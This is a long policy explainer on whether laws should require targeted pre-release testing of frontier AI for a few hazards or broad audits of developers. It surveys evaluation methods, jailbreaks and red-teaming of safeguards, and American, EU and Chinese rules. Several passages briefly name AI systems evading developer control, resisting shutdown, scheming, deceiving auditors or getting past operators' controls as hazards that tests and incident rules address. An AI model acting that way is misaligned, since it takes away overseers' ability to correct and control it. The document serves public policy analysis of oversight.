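# Targeted testing or broad audits of frontier AI: which hazards justify a mandatory test before release

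## What is the difference between targeted testing and a broad audit?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer for their user. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Lawmakers more often define them by computing power, cost or revenue.

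Developers usually run a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a frontier model's capabilities or safeguards before customers or the public get it. Governments are now deciding how much of this testing to require. One option is targeted testing, which requires evaluation only for a short, named list of hazards, chiefly help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. The alternative is a broad audit, an independent examination that covers many hazards, or that covers the developer's security, records and decisions as well as the model.

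### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

Much of what follows comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The Forum is a non-profit body of leading AI developers, so this is the industry's account of its own practice.

Targeted testing starts with threat modelling. Specialists in fields such as virology or network security describe how someone might use the model to cause severe harm, drawing on past cases and forecasts of the model's capabilities. They look especially for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most would-be attackers today. For a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, the bottleneck may be the hands-on laboratory work.

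Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. The cheapest to run are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises that a computer can score. A biology benchmark might cover practical research tasks. In a cyber test, the model might have to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release, testing may stop there. Otherwise, the testers test the bottlenecks themselves or simulate a long stretch of the attack with human participants.

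Simulations with people can measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives internet search as an example of such a tool. Suppose 100 novices try a harmless version of a dangerous procedure with only the internet, and 10 succeed. Another 100 also have the model, and 25 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. This comparison can't be made from a benchmark score alone. But an uplift study takes far longer to run than a benchmark, and experts can still dispute what its results mean, because the harmless organism used in the study may be easier to handle than the lethal one, and the laboratory may be better equipped than a terrorist's makeshift one.

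For this part of the work, testers want to remove the model's safeguards, which are measures that stop people from using a capable model for harm, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. A model that refuses a question can get the same low score as a model that does not know the answer, and attackers can often get round refusals with clever prompts ("jailbreaks") or a little extra training. Developers therefore keep versions that rarely refuse. They also give the model good prompts, software tools and extra computing time, to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of it. Deciding how much of this effort is enough takes judgement. Techniques also improve after release, sometimes within months, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving a margin or treating results as valid for a limited time. Under agreements of May 2026, developers may also give versions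 with reduced or no safeguards to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

Then the safeguards go back on, and testers try to break them. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure for this. The developer first turns its rules into requirements that someone could show are not met. "Users are not allowed to mount cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from mounting cyberattacks", preferably specifying which attackers. The developer then lists the safeguards it relies on and collects evidence that they work, for instance from red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. It plans regular re-tests, because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and finally writes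 a justification that outsiders can criticise. The procedure does not cover theft of the model.

The developer then compares both sets of results with its capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Because the threshold is written in words and the results are numbers, developers commonly use human experts as a reference point. If a novice with the model still does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains. That inference fails if danger begins well below expert level, or if the specialists picked the wrong bottleneck. A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, and usually leads to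 further tests or precautionary safeguards.

The last step is the decision on release, which the companies' own frameworks leave to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes what appears to be an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Under that version, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision, and informed the board and a separate oversight trust before going ahead. They could release the model if its abilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place. This whole process takes time, but some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days with a model before release where they used to get weeks.

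### What an audit adds

An excellent evaluation of this sort can still leave outsiders unsure whether the company acted on it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model, system or organisation, from verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Their proposed audit combines both. A third party with deep access to non-public information checks the developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards.

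A capability test can form part of an audit, but having outsiders run the test does not make it one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessors especially for highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. An assessor who answers a single question on such a subject may never learn what the company did with the answer.

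An auditor would also read governance records, interview staff, and examine how the company trains its models and divides up its computing hardware. Each of these can expose something that a test of the public product would miss. Interviews may reveal a habit of cutting corners before a launch, and hardware records may point to a large unannounced model that the company uses internally. Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the public version's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

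They worry generally about what they call an abstraction error, where an examiner's findings are correct for the part examined but not for the whole company. For example, a flagship chatbot may pass every test while a version for a single customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions, runs with weaker controls.

In practice, though, "audit" covers a wide range of effort. The lowest of the paper's four assurance levels is a review of one system over a few weeks, with limited access to internal information, which is fairly similar to a targeted test by an outside body. The paper's authors regard this level as the peak of current practice. The next level takes months and examines company practices more broadly. The two highest, which are meant to catch deliberate deception, are not yet feasible. An audit also needs a standard to measure the company against. If the only standard is the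 company's own policy, the auditor can find that the company kept its promises without learning whether they were adequate. The authors accept this point, and they are not neutral about the value of outside scrutiny, because several work at organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

### Four choices in one argument

A law on testing has to specify at least four things: which models it covers, which hazards it covers, whether the examiner assesses the model or the company, and what happens after a bad result. The law can be narrow on one of these and broad on another, so "targeted" and "broad" are not two ends of a single scale.

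A "blanket" requirement can mean one that covers all models or one that covers all hazards. China's rules come closer to the first meaning. As Carvao (2026) describes them in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, public-facing generative AI services must undergo security assessments and go on a state register, whether or not they are near the frontier. Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to the second. Their audits would reach only the few companies at the frontier, but would cover four large categories of risk: deliberate misuse; unintended behaviour, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators in ways they cannot readily stop; information security; and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The objection that small firms cannot afford the paperwork is therefore strong against China's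 rules but weak against Brundage and colleagues' proposal, while the reverse is true of the objection that nobody knows how to measure emotional dependence.

Official testers differ on which hazards to test for, too. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Britain's AI Security Institute has also examined societal impacts, including how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs.

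A law can require checks on both the model and the company. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, names only cyber threats and chemical, biological or radiological weapons. But developers would have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans along with the model, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An audit can also focus on one hazard. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report that a rewrite of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add audit duties specifically for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Illinois has passed a requirement for annual independent audits, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), whereas the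 timing of a pre-deployment test depends on when the model is due for release.

Developers probably care most about the consequences of an evaluation. In the mildest case, the examiner writes a report. techUK (2024) noted that the British government did not intend its early evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Even a voluntary scheme may bind developers in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's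 framework a "de facto" licensing system.

| Proposal or practice | Models | Hazards | What the examiner looks at | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvao's proposal | A narrow class of frontier systems | A list that Congress specifies | Mainly the model | Open, but with time limits and appeal rights |
| American AI Security Act | "Covered foundation models" | Cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | The model, plus information on training, tests and deployment plans | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations |
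| UK AISI's testing | Frontier models | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; societal impacts; autonomy | The model and its safeguards | No "safe" or "unsafe" stamp |
| Brundage and colleagues' audits | Frontier models whose weights the developer keeps private | Four broad categories | The whole company | A report, with a chance to fix problems before publication |

*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a debate that was until recently split between "doomers", who wanted testing before release, and "accelerationists", who wanted the government to stay out until existing law had visibly failed. Some people still largely reject testing. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, fears that government checks before launch would slow companies down to "the speed of Washington", as Carvao reports. But many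 others now accept some testing and disagree about its terms. Carvao wants Congress to name the models and the risks and set deadlines. In *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier argues that only Congress can make vetting mandatory, and that any such law should have an expiry date so that the tests do not stay fixed on old threats. Janet Vestal Kelly of the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future welcomed vetting because it could protect children, jobs and the nation. A test for cyber and biological weapons would do little to protect children or jobs, so people who agree that models need vetting may still want quite different tests.

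American policy has changed direction more than once. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. President Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Pre-release testing became central to policy again in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Claude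 Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. CAISI had meanwhile kept the two older agreements in renegotiated form and had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, but the order that Trump signed on 2 June left it voluntary.

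## What do current laws and bills require developers to test for?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires developers to submit a model to a government test before release. The federal scheme that grew out of Trump's 2 June order is voluntary and tests only for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. California's law binds developers but lets them choose the tests and decide what a bad result means. The European Union names four hazards for developers to assess, but it also lets them set the pass mark. China requires an assessment before public launch, mostly for forbidden content.

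| Law, order or bill | Hazards | Who tests | Voluntary or binding | After a bad result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capability | NSA, with classified benchmarks | Voluntary | No licensing power | Agencies finished the framework in August |
| US: CAISI agreements | Cyber, biological, chemical | CAISI | Voluntary | Developer decides | Five companies had signed by May |
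| US: White House Accord | Cyber, biological, chemical; models gaining unintended access | Company team and outside auditor | Voluntary | Company fixes the problem | Six signatories; auditors due by 31 December |
| US bill: American AI Security Act | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | NSA | Binding | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | In committee since November |
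| US bill: FRONTIER Act | Help with weapons, autonomous crime, evading control | Developer, checked by a licensed private verifier | Binding | Corrective action; Commerce may suspend a model in an emergency | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| US bill: AI Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control, weaponisation, infrastructure, civil liberties, labour markets | Energy Department | Binding | Only refusal to take part bars release | Introduced September 2025 |
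| California: SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Developer | Binding | Developer follows its own framework | In force |
| New York: RAISE Act | Similar to California | Developer | Binding | Similar to California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Similar to California | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Binding | Similar to California | Passed |
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | Weapons, cyber, loss of control, manipulation, and others the developer finds | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Act binding, code voluntary | No release until the risk is acceptable | In force |
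| China: generative AI rules | Mainly forbidden content | Provider, with state registration | Binding | No registration, so no public launch | In force |

### Federal testing by consent

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the three agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Coverage therefore depends on what a model can do, whereas most of the other laws base it on computing power or revenue. As a result, a developer may not know whether the order covers its model until someone has run the benchmark on it.

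The NSA administers the benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, so this period can start well before the public launch. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A White House official said the agencies had met their August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests would apply only to top-tier models from American developers and would exempt cheaper software, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Because the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, Conner could not determine which models it covers or whether participating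 developers may still share their models with foreign governments.

It is less clear whether developers can refuse in practice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the eight weeks after the order, when an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week restricted rollout. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, thinks the companies went along because resisting would have been worse for them. That is her interpretation of their motives, but the shutdown shows that the government has legal tools outside the voluntary scheme, and any company deciding whether to volunteer knows this.

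CAISI's agreements have an even weaker legal basis. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, and it tests models because companies let it. Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would write the voluntary agreements into statute. It covers risks to national or economic security, "including" cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, so the centre could look at other hazards without another law. The committee approved a batch of AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

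CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under the new name, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. They deal with AI agents that act without instruction and get past their operators' controls. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before resuming work, and notify the government. This is official guidance on a form of loss of control, but it covers how to respond to incidents and does not set a test.

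The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They also promised outside audits. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against.

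### What the bills in Congress would change

The American AI Security Act comes closest to pure targeted testing. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would review each covered model before its first release and again before the developer deployed a substantially modified version. The bill's list of hazards omits loss of control and nuclear weapons, although SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU code all include nuclear weapons. According to MeriTalk, the bill's sponsor, Gottheimer, argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill assumes that the NSA has the capacity. If the review overran its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed NSA would in effect make the test voluntary.

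The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would rely much more on auditors. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the term "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must come from a single incident, and must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of these ways:

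- The model gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It also excludes dangerous information in a model's answer if people can already find it in much the same form in a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A similar answer from a rival's chatbot would not qualify for this exclusion.

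A company's obligations would depend on its size. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report, no later than the model's release, listing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance every year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an independent verification organisation, which is a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use.

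The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both, but it does not prescribe how to calculate this. Applicants for a verifier's licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would decide whether these were good enough and set minimum requirements, so two licensed verifiers might well test for the same hazard differently.

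Under the July text, a company would not have to wait for its verifier's approval before releasing a model. After a critical report, the company would have 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government justified a shutdown like Anthropic's on that ground, it would have to follow these steps and defend the order in court.

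The bill's future is uncertain. It began as part of a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft's audit duties and its freeze on state laws would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July text has no expiry date and would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, as Saxena reported. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him.

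Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests would cover loss of control, scheming, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. A test run before release probably could not measure a model's effect on labour markets. A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but a poor result would not lead to an automatic ban.

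Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of designated models to report certain discoveries within seven days, but it would not require tests. Those discoveries could include the theft of a model, an attempt by a model to resist shutdown, or evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A developer that doesn't look for such abilities would therefore have less to report.

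All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass them first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, so Gottheimer and Trahan could reintroduce their bills as members of the majority, while Hawley and Obernolte would need Democratic partners.

### State laws leave the choice of tests to developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to block a model's release.

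California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the two differ on cyberattacks. SB 53 covers a model's help to people only where the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and it covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It would therefore not cover a criminal gang that used a model to write malware and then closely directed an attack that did $2 billion of damage to a chain of hospitals. The FRONTIER Act probably would, since it adds "cyber weapon" to the list, although it does not define the term. The federal order of June is concerned with this kind of capability, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without testing for the hazard that prompted federal testing.

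SB 53 rests on an approach that a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), describes at length. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. I find no fixed list of mandatory tests in such a scheme, and the omission is deliberate. The report argues that a legislature that acts too early may entrench bad tests, while one that waits may leave the public exposed, so the law should first produce evidence for later rules.

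The weakness is that a company can comply by following an undemanding framework of its own. The yearly audit under Illinois's SB 315 would catch only a company that broke its promises. New York's RAISE Act follows California's model and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that the FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would replace all three states' frontier safety laws with federal rules.

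### Europe names the hazards, and China tests mostly for content

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

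- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making them much easier for newcomers;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

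None of these definitions sets a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage, so a developer can't exclude a hazard by arguing that the damage would stay under $1 billion. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The hospital attack would clearly fall under the code, and so would a large-scale campaign to mislead voters, which none of the American definitions of catastrophic risk would cover.

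The code is less strict about what counts as a pass, because each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories must put safety measures in place to ensure that systemic risks "are acceptable" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025), and they may release a model only if it meets their criteria. The European Commission can question a developer's judgement, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies for breaches of the Act by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

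Companies have begun to address California's and Europe's rules in the same document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices line up with both SB 53 and the EU code. It sets risk tiers under the code's four headings, so in this case the longer European list has also shaped a document that an American company uses at home. However, METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

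China's rules, by contrast, focus on the content that models produce. The national standard for the country's security assessments lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. It also defines a pass more specifically than any of the other regimes. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. A non-binding Chinese framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but the standard's pass marks apply only to content.

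## Why limit mandatory tests to a few hazards?

The case for a short list rests on six claims:

1. A general-purpose technology can cause too many kinds of harm for one examiner to cover.
2. Few people can test for the gravest harms, and some of the knowledge they need is classified.
3. If a test has no clear pass mark, officials decide at their own discretion.
4. A government that controls release can use that power for political ends.
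5. Most other harms are easier to deal with where people use a model than where a company builds it.
6. Republicans and Democrats can agree on a narrow mandate.

If all six claims hold, Congress should require tests for a few grave and measurable hazards and leave the rest to other laws. But some people who make these claims want no mandate at all, and another, the most prominent critic of licensing, wants private auditors to inspect whole companies.

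### One examiner for every harm

People often compare mandatory testing to the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a new drug off the market until trials have shown that it is safe and effective. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this "approval regulation", in which the government requires a minimum set of experiments and grants a licence based at least partly on the results. They think a simplistic version would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed compound for a stated illness, while a developer can change what a model does after release by giving it new tools or more training. The harms of AI are also so uncertain that nobody can reliably estimate their probabilities.

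Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a similar objection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that the risks are so varied that it is hard to imagine a single licensing body handling them all, and that such a body would hold too much power over a fundamental technology. But he does want the government to fund specialised tests for national-security risks at CAISI and other agencies. He also wants a network of private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, to inspect the biggest developers and check their claims about safeguards.

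This second proposal is close to a broad audit. Ball proposed an earlier version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. By June 2026 he wanted certified auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework and to examine how it controls the use of AI to build its next models, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. Ball has an interest in the outcome because he was joining OpenAI, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported about a week before his essay appeared, though he said the essay did not represent OpenAI's views. His objection about scope is a reason not to give every hazard to one agency, but several auditors could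 still examine many hazards by dividing them up.

The shortage of experts is a better reason for a short list. Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*, a June essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that nobody he knew in the administration had worked on frontier AI. Officials had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then fired him within days. Paul Roetzer, the head of SmarterX, guesses that the United States has at most about 500 top-tier AI researchers, and doubts that any would leave a lab to work for the government. Tests for weapons hazards also need people with security clearances, which is one of Gottheimer's reasons for giving the job to the NSA.

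A government with too few examiners should test for the gravest hazards first. However, the shortage is not evidence of how large the untested hazards are. It also varies by field. Dropping a test for psychological harm would not free any virologists, although it might free some of the engineers whom every kind of test needs to get the best performance out of a model.

Scarcity also doesn't clearly favour government testing of a few hazards over private audits of many. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thezvi reports that Trahan agrees the federal government cannot verify every model itself. Her FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers instead. Roetzer's worry applies to her plan too, because people who could audit a frontier developer can usually earn far more working for one.

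### Pass marks and political leverage

The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 gave critics a real example of testing without a pass mark. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do before it could release a model as capable as Mythos. He argued that officials without a standard will keep refusing releases because they have no way to tell whether a model is safe. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "almost vibes-based system" in comments to Politico, reported by PYMNTS.

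De Mooy suggests that the government could publish the level of automated hacking ability that triggers a review and keep the test itself classified. It did something similar in export control, where for decades it published the encryption key length at which its rules applied but kept its assessment methods secret. A contributor to Just Security sees the June order's cyber benchmark as the foundation for a workable mandatory regime.

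This supports a short list to some extent, because it is easier to write a threshold for hacking than for damage to public trust. But the benchmark only determines which models the government reviews. To decide which of those models may go on sale, officials would also have to specify which safeguards are good enough. The government was already concerned mainly with one hazard in June, and its decisions were still opaque, so even with a short list, someone has to write and publish a clear standard.

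Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to requiring government approval before release, even for a narrow set of hazards. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), he argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. In China, he writes, registration began as a light requirement after launch, but regulators came to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology.

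China's 2023 rules are an imperfect precedent for a test of hacking ability. As Carvao notes, they applied to services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", so political control was part of their purpose from the start. A US case is more relevant. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and Tom's Hardware reported in June that the case was still open. The NSA, which had the leading role in the cyber test, is part of the Defense Department, which was in court with one of the main companies the NSA would be testing.

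The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, predicts that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that are out of political favour. It considers the danger especially high because AI can produce expressive content. Requiring approval before release could also violate the First Amendment if courts treat models as partly speech, according to an article reproduced by Encode. The amendment forbids "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before expressing something.

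Loesel would prefer developers to keep offering their models to CAISI voluntarily. He published this advice on 7 May, before the government used an export-control order against Anthropic and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The voluntary scheme Loesel prefers therefore left the government with the leverage he fears. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. A statute with deadlines and appeals could well restrain officials more than the voluntary arrangement has.

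Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, proposed restraints in a letter to Trump on 11 May. Reviewers would step aside if their agency was in litigation, a contract dispute or an enforcement action with the company. The government would publish its methods and findings, apart from trade secrets and dangerous details, and Congress's audit office could inspect the process. These rules would help, but recusal is a problem when experts are scarce. If the NSA's staff had to step aside from a review of Anthropic, it is unclear who else could run a classified cyber test.

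A long list of hazards is somewhat easier to abuse for political ends than a short one. An official who wants a pretext to block a model will find one more easily among twenty vaguely worded hazards than in a test of whether the model can break into a computer network. Fear of abuse is therefore a reason to prefer a short list, but it is also a reason to have no mandatory tests at all, so people who cite it in support of a mandatory cyber test need to explain why that test would be safe from abuse.

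### Leaving other harms to the point of use

Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, considers regulating how AI is used within a country broadly feasible and already under way. He contrasts this with regulating frontier development, where governments struggle to verify compliance. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to help decide who gets a loan. A financial regulator can examine the bank's actual decisions and compare applicants of different races. Someone testing the model before release would have to guess which banks would use it, with what instructions and on which customers.

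*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that advocates of this approach also say it leaves developers free to experiment without licences and numerous technical standards. The paper itself favours rules for large developers over rules for either models or uses. The approach works best when the user is identifiable, has something to lose and can remedy the harm. A bank making loans meets those conditions but a terrorist with a pathogen does not, which is probably the best reason for treating weapons differently from loans.

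A mandatory test before release also works poorly when the user is the developer. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Encode's article, thinks that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She says barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would lengthen the time when only the company has access to its most advanced models. Her objection applies whether the mandatory tests cover a few hazards or many.

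Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have long disputed apocalyptic claims about the environment, suggest choosing which hazards deserve attention by tracing, step by step, how AI could lead to a catastrophe. They expect the new risks to look more like old ones than people usually admit. They criticise a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, for using human extinction as its standard. The study ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and a government would want to prevent it.

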